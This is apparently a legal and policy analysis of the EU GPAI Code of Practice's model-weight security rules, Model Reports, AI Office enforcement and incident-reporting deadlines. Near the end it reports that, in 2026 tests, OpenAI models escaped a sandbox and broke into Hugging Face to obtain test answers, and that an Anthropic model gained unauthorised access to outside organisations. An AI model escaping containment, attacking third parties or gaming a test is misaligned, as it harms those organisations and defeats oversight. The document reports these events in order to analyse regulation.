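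| Network authentication | 802.1x | 802.1x from SL3 |
| Critical software updates | Regular | At SL3, within two days on personal devices and seven on production systems |
| People with access to weights | As few as needed | At SL3, up to 100 with limited output, 50 on an isolated network and 20 who can make copies |
| Confidential computing | As appropriate | From SL4, when available |
| Independent layers of defence | No number given | Two at SL3, four at SL4, eight at SL5 |

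The Code's list in Appendix 4 includes controls from several RAND levels, many of them in a looser form. A provider could therefore implement every control on it and still be vulnerable to the attackers it has named. For example, if it took updating software "regularly" to mean once a month, a criminal group would have several weeks to exploit a published flaw. Measure 6.2 makes the list only a minimum and requires the provider's controls to meet the Security Goal.

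RAND's lists do not settle the matter either, because RAND says they are not a standard and only show roughly which measures go with which level of protection. It also warns that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. For example, good encryption is of little use if an unprotected copy of the weights exists.

### Substituting a control, or phasing it in

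A provider may replace any control in Appendix 4 with another that achieves the same objective. The Code gives the company's organisation and digital infrastructure as examples of reasons to do so. A provider may therefore depart from the list because of cost or old equipment, but it must still meet the objective.

Some objectives are for "reduction of the risk" of an event, such as malware infection, while others are for "prevention" of an event, such as unauthorised access to weights in use. A replacement for a control with a prevention objective has to meet a higher standard.

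The provider may also introduce controls in stages as the model becomes more capable. A model in its first weeks of training, for example, rarely needs as much protection as a finished one. But the provider's Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risk, must describe in advance which protections would be needed at each tier of risk. The framework must also include an estimate of when the provider's models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.

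Some protections take longer to obtain than a model takes to train. Thiergart and colleagues point out that security features in AI chips take years to develop, and that companies have to approach the manufacturers while a chip is still being designed. A provider that waits until its model is dangerous to order the hardware will be too late, so the phasing rule is useful mainly for controls a company can switch on quickly.

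### A provider without confidential computing on some of its machines

Suppose a provider runs its newest model in two data centres. The chips in one support confidential computing, but the older chips in the other do not. The provider's Security Goal lists the benchmark criminal group and insiders as threats.

The provider could argue that confidential computing is not "appropriate" on the older machines. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to achieve the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so the provider would have to show that the control is unsuitable or unnecessary there. The chips' lack of the feature is a weak argument, since the provider chose to put the model on them. It is safer to treat the gap as a substitution and choose other controls that meet the same objective, which is to prevent unauthorised access to the weights while the model is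 in use.

The provider should begin by listing who could read the memory of a running machine. An administrator could, and so could malware with an administrator's powers or a technician with physical access. If the provider rents the machines, the landlord's staff may also be able to. Each of these routes needs its own answer, and RAND's measures for SL3 suggest several:

- The machines run nothing except the model and share no hardware with other companies.
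- They run only software that the security team has reviewed and at least two people have approved.
- No administrator has standing access. Temporary access requires a reason and a second person's approval.
- Customers and ordinary staff can reach the model only through an interface that accepts and returns text.
- The total data leaving the machines is limited, so that copying the weights would take years.
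- The building has two locked or guarded barriers, and staff search it regularly for unknown devices.

None of these measures would prevent an intruder with full control of a machine from reading the weights in its memory, though the limit on outgoing data would make the weights hard to send out. The provider therefore has to explain in its Model Report, the document it gives the AI Office, why the measures together achieve the objective. A persuasive explanation would cover each route, report what happened when testers tried to steal the weights, and state the remaining risk. If the explanation is weak, the provider can keep the newest model in the first data centre and use the older machines for models whose theft would do less harm.

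The same substitutes would be much less convincing if the Security Goal included defending against intelligence agencies. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points and wants the essential protections built into specialised hardware. Substitutes made up mostly of software rules and approvals would then fail where a state is strongest.

The newer chips do not fully solve the problem either. In mid-2024, RAND described confidential computing for this purpose as not ready for production, and in March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection depends on a separate secure processor in the host machine, and manufacturers generally do not claim to protect against physical attacks. Physical attacks matter most when a provider installs a closed model on a bank's own servers, because the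 people with access to the machines then work for the bank.

### What Anthropic, Google and OpenAI say about their own security

In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker roughly estimated that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. This was a personal estimate, and the speaker acknowledged that no company states its level publicly. If the estimate was right, the Code's minimum was demanding for at least some companies at the time.

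Anthropic's published policy has come closest to the Code's benchmark. Its "ASL-3" security standard, as defined in 2025, requires a model to be "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal its weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company applied the standard when it released Claude Opus 4. The controls Anthropic announced for this standard in October 2024 resemble those in Appendix 4, including temporary access to weights, approval by several people and outside red teams. They also include fake model weights as bait for intruders, which the Code does not mention.

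The Code and Anthropic's ASL-3 standard differ mainly on insiders. In May 2025 Anthropic amended the standard to exclude "sophisticated insiders", as well as insiders working for a state, from the threats it covers. The Code's definition has no such exception and expressly includes a senior member of the research team. Anthropic has signed the Code, so the Security Goal it gives the AI Office should be broader than ASL-3 was.

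Anthropic then rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the old version committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place on time. Anthropic now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if competitors match them, and it has turned RAND's SL4 into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, though the company did not lower its existing protections.

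Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a "voluntary framework", and the company can rewrite it at any time. The Code is also voluntary, but a signatory cannot lower the Code's minimum by editing its own policy. A customer therefore needs to read both documents to know what Anthropic has promised.

Google's position seems harder to reconcile with the Code. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework, most likely Google DeepMind's, that recommends security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" for models that could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It does so on the grounds that the groups who would gain most from such a model have low or medium resources and are unlikely to be able to mount a theft at the level of RAND's third category. The framework says it adopts RAND's goals and principles rather than its specific measures.

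SL2 is one level below the Code's benchmark. The argument also depends on the thief being the eventual user, but a capable criminal group could steal a model and sell it or post it online. As a signatory, Google cannot use this reasoning to leave the benchmark group out of its Security Goal. Google may well have set a higher goal for the AI Office than its framework suggests, and the framework is a company policy that also serves other purposes.

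RAND noted that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, also links a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer both contributed to the draft by Thiergart and colleagues on defence against states. The draft says explicitly that contributing does not imply endorsement, so their contributions do not commit either company to SL5.

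Documents from 2026 suggest that all three companies may need to revisit their goals. Thiergart and colleagues consider SL5 most relevant to a laboratory close to automating AI research, and OpenAI has said it expects to have automated researchers by 2028. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but added, as its system cards had, that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Since Measure 6.1 refers to expected capabilities, a signatory in this position should already be considering the attackers such a model would attract.

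### Is the minimum too low against states?

RAND's findings give critics of the benchmark a strong case. A stolen model is cheap to run, and states have far greater means to steal one than the group described in the Code's glossary does. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber-capable nations can carry out SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year. If each attempt independently had only a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would be about 64%.

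The benchmark may also weaken over time. It defines attackers by team size, time and budget, but AI tools now let the same ten people do more. A provider that designed its defences around what such a group could do in 2024 would underestimate it today.

The Code's benchmark is only one part of the security goal. A provider must also name the other attackers it expects, and the developer of a leading model could hardly claim that no state is interested in it. But the provider makes the first judgement about whom to expect, and every attacker it names obliges it to pay for stronger controls. The AI Office would have to challenge a goal that left out states, and Measure 6.1 gives the Office no benchmark for what defending against a state involves.

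Another reply is that stricter security hampers a company's work. RAND found that SL4 requires considerably greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Its experts could not agree, for instance, whether a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. According to the framework quoted in the 2025 review, society could adapt to some thefts, partly through automated cyber-defence, so the harm to innovation from the highest levels of security would outweigh their benefits. That is plausible for some hacking tools, which defenders can use as well, but less so for help with biological weapons, where defences are difficult to build even according to the same framework.

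The strongest reply, at least for SL5, concerns feasibility. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching this level was "currently not possible". Thiergart and colleagues, whose task force wants companies to have the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029, propose a network with no connection to the outside world. They are not sure that private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. Such a network also suits a model that a laboratory uses internally much better than one that banks call over the internet. If the Code had made SL5 the minimum for every model, providers could hardly have sold their models.

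Whether SL4 is warranted is harder to decide. It would be excessive for a model that is barely above the 10^25 threshold and has no especially strong dangerous capabilities. For the few most capable models, the benchmark group alone is too weak a test, and the answer depends largely on how much weight the AI Office gives to the words "other expected threat actors".

Companies made the opposite complaint, that the drafts prescribed too much detail. They had a point, since a named protocol such as 802.1x can become outdated and may not suit every network. The experts who chaired the drafting say they took feedback from providers over several rounds and made "difficult trade-offs". The final text keeps the detailed list but lets a provider replace any item on it. This flexibility makes the Code harder to check from outside, because two signatories may have quite different controls, and the public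 sees at most a summary of the reports that explain why.

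## Documenting the protections and answering to the AI Office

A signatory of the Code explains its security to the AI Office in two documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company manages systemic risk across all its models, and the Model Report covers a particular model. A provider that has not signed does not have to produce these specific documents, but the AI Office expects a comparable account of its measures. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information from providers and fine them, whether or not they have signed.

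### When the documents are due

The deadlines below come from the Code's text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. In the example, a provider notifies the Commission on 4 January 2027 that its model will pass the 10^25 threshold, and launches the model on 1 March.

| Step | Deadline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the framework | Four weeks after notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before launch | 1 February |
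| Give the AI Office the framework | Five business days after confirming it | 8 February |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By launch | 1 March |
| Give it the full report after a permitted delay | Up to 15 business days later | 22 March |
| Update the report on one of the provider's most capable models | At least every six months | 1 September |
| Give the AI Office an update to either document | Five business days after confirming it | Depends on the update |

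A provider has "confirmed" a document once it has the approvals its own governance rules require. The five days run from that internal sign-off, so if the board takes two months to approve an update, the AI Office waits those two months too. The Code limits this delay only loosely, since Model Report updates are due within a "reasonable amount of time" after the provider learns that one is necessary. The rule is stricter for deliberate changes to a model, where the provider must finish the updated report before it releases the change.

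The permitted delay matters more for security than for most other subjects. A provider may use it only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, and it must immediately submit an interim report. That report must justify why the model's risks are acceptable and describe anything about the model that materially changes the wider risk landscape, but it can omit the section on security. A new model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office learns which attackers the model's protections are meant to stop.

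A provider can also skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed since the last report, or if a more capable model will replace it within a month. If a provider moved an unchanged model to a cheaper data centre with weaker controls, the six-monthly rule would not require a new report. The provider would have to update the report only if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the move materially undermined its case that the risks were acceptable, and the provider makes that judgement first. If the bank keeps an older model, the regular updates probably stop once that model is no longer among the provider's most capable.

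The company must review its framework at least every 12 months after a model's launch, or sooner if, for example, the security measures have become materially less effective. The review must record each time the company departed from the framework and why. A regulator would probably learn more from that record than from the framework itself. But the Code only requires signatories to send the framework and its updates, so the AI Office may have to ask for the review.

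### The security part of the Model Report

Under Measure 7.3, the Model Report must describe four things about security:

- the Security Goal;
- all the security measures it has implemented;
- how those measures meet the goal, including how far they follow international standards or other guidance such as RAND's report;
- for each listed control the provider has replaced, why the substitute achieves the same objective.

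The third item requires an explanation from the provider, not just a list of controls. The comparison with RAND is also the closest the Code comes to requiring providers to report a security level. A provider does not have to state that it has reached SL3, but the AI Office can largely infer whether it has from a candid comparison. Under the fourth item, the provider with older chips in one of its data centres would have to justify its substitutes for confidential computing.

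The report must also cover the next six months, describing how the provider intends to develop the model, how future versions may differ in capability, and which new security measures the provider plans for them. This lets the AI Office compare the expected capabilities with the planned protection before those versions exist.

Measure 7.4 requires the provider to attach any available reports from independent outside reviews of its security. The word "available" weakens this requirement considerably, because the Code requires outside security reviews only if the provider's own expertise is inadequate. A provider that considers its team good enough may have nothing to attach. A provider that used no outside evaluator to test the model's capabilities must justify the omission in the report, but Measure 7.4 has no equivalent rule for security reviews. Existing confidentiality agreements also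 limit what the provider must hand over, and the reviewers keep control over publication of their findings.

Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail throughout. Even a complete report is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The Code's introduction, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, applies this limit to everything done under the Code.

### What the AI Office sees and what customers see

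The AI Office receives the full Model Report, and the provider may redact passages only where national security laws require it. Most of the leading providers are American, so US law could in principle stop them from giving a European regulator some details, probably those about defences against foreign intelligence services. The Act's confidentiality rules prevent the AI Office from passing the report on to a bank that asks for it.

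The public gets less information than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, a signatory publishes a summary of its framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It may leave out anything whose disclosure would weaken its security or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must include a high-level description of the security measures. A provider need not publish that summary if the model counts as at least as safe as one that has already been through the process.

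This secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief. But it also limits what a customer such as a bank can find out. From a typical summary, the bank might learn that the provider encrypts the weights and hires red teams, but probably not that half the machines running the model lack confidential computing, or that the provider has asked the AI Office to accept substitutes. The Code allows a provider to show a customer more under a confidentiality agreement but does not require it.

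The AI Office can also ask for records that no one else sees. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its evaluations and its safety measures for at least ten years after launch. Security measures are not on that list and fall under a looser duty to keep track of the processes and key decisions involved in managing systemic risk. The provider may compile this information when the AI Office asks. The ten-year period appears to apply only to the detailed descriptions, but a provider would be wise to keep its security records just as long, because it may have to prove years after a theft how the model was protected at the time.

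### Who inside the provider answers for security

Commitment 8 requires signatories to divide responsibility for systemic risk among named parts of the company. Measure 8.1 sets out four responsibilities and an arrangement for assigning them. A company that follows this arrangement is presumed to have met the measure, provided the arrangement suits the model's risks. The examples in the last column apply the arrangement to security.

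| Responsibility | Who holds it | What this could mean for security |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, or another independent body | Asking why the Security Goal leaves out foreign states |
| Ownership | The executives who run research and products | Choosing which data centres hold the model and paying for controls |
| Support and monitoring | An executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer | Assessing whether the controls are strong enough |
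| Assurance | The head of internal audit or a similar person, with outside help as appropriate | Checking the other work and reporting to the board |

This arrangement will be familiar to banks, which commonly separate the people who take risks from those who monitor the risks and those who audit both groups. The separation matters because the head of product, who wants to launch on time, is a poor judge of whether a missing control should delay the launch. The Code therefore bars the executive who monitors the risk from also running research or products.

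The Code's arrangement does not mention a chief information security officer, who in most companies would run the controls. The Code bars the monitoring executive from leading "core business activities", but running security is not one of them. Read literally, the Code would let one person build the defences and judge whether they are good enough. The audit function would then be the only independent check below the board, so a cautious provider would give the monitoring to someone else.

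*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a European Commission study dated 28 October, examines how to interpret these rules. Its abstract identifies Measure 8.1 as the part that most needs clarification. The study analyses the wording, context and purpose of the measures, compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers a checklist. As a research report, it does not bind providers or courts, but it can help providers decide what to prioritise.

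One of the study's principles is *effet utile*, the idea that a rule should be read so that it works in practice. This gives some force to Measure 8.2, under which the people responsible for risk must have adequate staff, money, information and computing power. A chief risk officer, for example, cannot do the job without seeing the security team's test results. Measure 8.3 calls for a healthy risk culture, and its indicators include anonymous surveys showing that staff feel able to raise concerns. Punishing employees who take well-founded concerns to the authorities counts against a company. For security, Measure 8.3 could be the most useful of the three measures, since an engineer is more likely than the AI Office to notice an unprotected copy of the weights.

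### The powers the Commission gained in August 2026

Everything described so far depends on the provider's own account, which the Commission gained the power to test on 2 August 2026. The Chinese business report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) matches the main powers to four articles of the Act.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents a provider has drawn up under Article 55 and any other information it needs to assess compliance.

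Under **Article 92**, the AI Office can test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the provider's information is not enough or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The provider must give access to the model, for example through an API or the source code.

Under **Article 93**, the Commission can require a provider to mitigate a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding.

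These powers work less well for checking cybersecurity than for checking dangerous capabilities. Evaluators with access to a model can find out whether it helps people write malware, but they cannot learn from its answers whether the company encrypts the weights or how many employees can copy them. Article 92 provides for access to the model and does not mention visits to data centres. The AI Office therefore has to check security mostly through documents, or through technical access that goes well beyond an ordinary API.

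Article 93 has a related gap. As adopted in 2024, it lets the Commission require measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives, but it does not mention Article 55. For systemic risks, it lets the Commission require mitigation after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". If the AI Office discovered from documents alone that a provider was protecting its model weights poorly, it could not use the power covering Articles 53 and 54 to order better security. It would have to evaluate the model before requiring mitigation, or else limit the model's sale, agree on commitments with the provider, or impose a fine.

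**Article 101** sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's annual worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of EUR 20 billion, the maximum is:

0.03 × EUR 20 billion = EUR 600 million

The two limits are equal at a turnover of EUR 500 million. Below that, the fixed amount applies, so a start-up with a turnover of EUR 100 million could in theory pay 15% of that turnover. Both limits are maximums, and the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what would be proportionate. It can fine a provider only for acting intentionally or negligently.

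A provider can be fined for breaching Article 55, and also for refusing access to a model, ignoring a required measure or giving a misleading answer to a formal request. The fine for misleading answers applies to requests under Article 91, so it does not cover a Model Report that a signatory submits under the Code. If the AI Office doubts a statement in a report, it can ask about it in a formal request, and a misleading answer could then be fined.

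### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. Mätzler writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then, and that the AI Office now assumes providers have used the time to prepare their documentation.

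Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, explained some of the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked whether the companies had good cybersecurity for their models and physical infrastructure and, above all, how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what the companies do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a released model. The first two questions concern the cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d), which was therefore among the first parts of the Act that the Commission chose to check.

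Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said they included developers of the most advanced models. She said some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply to Euractiv. More than 30 companies received separate requests, about copyright rather than security. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request, after which the company risks a fine.

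In a later round of requests in October, the Commission sought information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *KI-Angriffe* (2026), from the German news agency dpa-AFX, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). During tests in the summer, OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, reports that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes each company had made to its risk assessment, security and safety practices.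 The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

By 6 December 2026, the Commission had received replies from both companies and was assessing them, a spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission had not announced a finding or a fine against any provider over its security, or published the answers to the August questions.

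If proceedings open, they may not deal much with model theft. In the summer incidents the models attacked other organisations, and none of these reports describes stolen weights. The escapes raise questions about sandboxing, which is one of the Code's security controls, but Stanciuc reports that the case under consideration concerns a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That would fall more naturally under point (b) of Article 55(1) than under the cybersecurity duty in point (d). Legal experts also doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. That argument is weaker for signatories, at least politically, because they have accepted in the Code that risk management covers development before release. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Commission's powers.

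### Whether the AI Office can check what it receives

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. A year earlier, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026) reports that eight think tanks have since called for an increase from 36 to 160 by 2030.

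The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, so 36 people would be roughly two to seven per provider. That might be workable if the staff only read reports, but they must also assess evaluations, investigate incidents and keep up with new models, and probably only some of them are security specialists. The chairs also warned that the number of models above the 10^25 threshold could reach the hundreds within a few years. They considered the quality of recruits as important as their number, and pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays technical staff well above usual government rates and approaches candidates directly.

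With so few staff, the AI Office is likely to investigate mainly in response to incidents or complaints, as AI Founders also expects. This is a poor fit for the cybersecurity duty because a provider can guard its weights badly for years without any visible sign, and by the time an incident reveals the weakness, the stolen copy of the weights can't be recovered.

The Commission replies that the law is strong enough. According to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), the EU points to the duty to examine and reduce risks, and to the penalties for ignoring it, which include very large fines and possibly a ban. Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin in October that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules", and the Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could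 make up for some of the missing staff.

The Commission can reasonably defend its speed. It sent its first requests 22 days after its powers took effect, and might open proceedings within six months of the summer's incidents. That is fast for a regulator using a new law, although *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) mentions critics who object to the pace. The Commission's answer on capacity is less convincing, because a maximum fine of EUR 600 million will deter a provider from neglecting its security only if the provider thinks the AI Office could find out.

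In an open letter in November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about themselves, because the most demanding duties rest on those declarations. Uuk gives computing use and evaluation results as the signatories' examples. Security would be harder to verify than either, because the evidence is spread across buildings, staff records and network logs that only the provider controls. Hiring more evaluators would help only partly. The AI Office could gain more by using Article 91 to request the raw results of the provider's own break-in tests, and by pressing providers to commission independent security reviews, which the Code leaves largely to their discretion.

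## Reporting a serious incident

The AI Office also depends on providers to tell it about serious incidents. Article 55(1)(c) requires them to report these "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The duty covers only events that count as serious incidents.

### Is the theft of a model a serious incident?

The Act's definition is in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes. A serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

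- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list does not mention theft of the weights, although a main purpose of the cybersecurity duty is to prevent it. A stolen copy may cause no harm for months. If someone later uses it to disable a hospital's computers, the theft has "indirectly" led to a listed harm, but a report at that point would do little to help the hospital.

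A regulator could try to apply the definition earlier. EU law protects intellectual property as property, so the loss of weights that cost hundreds of millions of euros to produce might count as serious harm to property. The provider would answer that it still has its weights and that nothing has been damaged. If the thief also took personal data, the regulator could rely on the fundamental right to data protection. But according to Mondaq's summary, the Commission's draft guidance on a parallel reporting duty for high-risk systems counts only infringements that significantly interfere with such rights on a large scale. Neither argument reliably covers a theft of weights alone.

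The Code fills this gap for signatories. Measure 9.3, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets a deadline for reporting "a serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks and the exfiltration of weights. The glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer", so opening the weights file without copying it would probably count. Commitment 9, on incident reporting, has no exemption for weaker models. If someone stole the older model that the bank in the earlier example still uses, the provider would have to report the theft, even though Commitment 6 no longer required it to protect the weights.

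The better reading of the Code is that signatories have promised to report a theft even if it causes none of the harms listed in the Act, because Measure 9.3 lists exfiltration separately from harm to people and property. But under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition of a term prevails over the Code's, and the Act defines "serious incident". A signatory could therefore argue that it need only report breaches that cause a listed harm, and that the Code only shortens the deadline for those.

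The Act's requirements for a company that has not signed the Code are less clear. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but PPC Land reports that the guidelines tie the term to the events in Article 3(49). The guidelines are not binding either way, so a non-signatory can argue that it need not report a theft until someone suffers harm. Even for a signatory, the Code's five-day deadline for reporting breaches is legally binding only to the extent that the Act itself requires such a report.

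There is a good case for reporting model theft before any harm occurs. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois, where three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. Arnold and Llerena argue that if reporting is limited to massive damage or loss of life, governments learn only what they would already know, and that model theft should be reportable even if it harms nobody. The Code goes further than the state laws on this point, and arguably further than the Act it is meant to implement.

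### What a report contains

Under Measure 9.1, signatories must look for incidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell customers and other outsiders how to report a problem. The reporting deadlines start only when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, so without this measure a provider could delay reporting by not looking for incidents.

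The first report covers seven points from Measure 9.2:

- when the incident started and ended;
- the harm, and who suffered it;
- the chain of events that led to it;
- which model was involved;
- the evidence of the model's involvement;
- what the provider has done or intends to do;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

The provider must record in the report which facts it does not yet know, so missing facts do not justify a delay. Later reports add a root cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed. They also describe any related patterns the provider has noticed, such as earlier near misses. The provider must keep its records for at least five years.

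The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. If it were, a provider's lawyers might advise it to say as little as possible.

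### The deadlines side by side

A single breach can trigger reports under several laws. The provider owes some of them and the bank owes others.

| Rule and event | Who reports to whom | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c): serious incident | Provider to the AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No fixed dates |
| Code: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Signatory to the AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | 2 days | Every four weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days of resolution |
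| Code: serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Same | 5 days | Same |
| Code: death | Same | 10 days | Same |
| Code: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | Same | 15 days | Same |
| DORA: major ICT-related incident | Bank to its financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | Intermediate report 72 hours after the first; final report one month after the latest intermediate report |
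| GDPR: personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Bank, as controller, to the data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware | Missing details as they become available |
| NIS2: significant incident | Cloud platform, data centre or other covered company to the national cybersecurity authority | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notification in 72 | Final report one month after the notification |
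| Cyber Resilience Act: actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident affecting a product's security | Manufacturer to the national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notification in 72 | Vulnerability: 14 days after a fix is available. Incident: one month after the notification |

The Code's first deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances". They start when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The deadlines are counted in calendar days, since the Code specifies "business days" elsewhere where those apply.

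Under DORA, a bank that first judges an incident minor and later reclassifies it as major has four hours from the reclassification to report it, even if the first 24 hours have passed. Broadly, an incident is major if it affects a critical service and passes further thresholds, such as those for clients affected, downtime or lost data. Banks report such incidents under DORA instead of NIS2. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties, the newest in the table, have applied since 11 September 2026.

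It is also unclear when the theft of a model counts as "resolved". The Code's definition requires corrective measures to rectify the harm "if possible" and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks. The provider cannot retrieve a copied model, so it could close the case and send its final report while the thief still has the weights.

A bank that provides a high-risk system, such as its own credit-scoring tool, will have another reporting duty under Article 73 of the Act once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. This duty should add little work, because financial firms already report major technology incidents under DORA and must file a separate report under the Act only for incidents affecting fundamental rights.

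In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single reporting point for these regimes, but the EU has not adopted it. The proposal is part of a Digital Omnibus on data and cybersecurity, which is separate from the AI omnibus of July 2026. According to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*, it would also extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and limit it to high-risk breaches.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that they want a national entry point in each country and an EU-level information point instead of a single portal. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026), a collection of national comments, records that six governments, including Germany and France, had objected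 that a single portal would not solve the underlying problem of differing reporting rules. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Until the law changes, a bank has to file each report separately, and the 72-hour deadline stands.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a powerful unreleased model in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The researchers had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The models left the test environment and compromised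 part of Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before these became public, and would send more information (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI may well have met the five-day deadline. If it first connected its models with the breach on 16 July, it had until 21 July, the day of its own announcement. If it knew earlier, its notice may have been late. The notice was also not necessarily a report that covered the seven points.

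Fischer and Presta doubt that OpenAI had to report the incident, because it caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no infringement of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property. They cite the legal scholars Bastians and Herbosch (2026). However, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the article they cite, concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

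The case for reporting is fairly strong under the Code, which OpenAI has signed and which lists cyberattacks among serious breaches. Under the Act alone, the case depends largely on whether the cost and disruption to Hugging Face amounted to "serious harm to property". The duty to report already applied in July.

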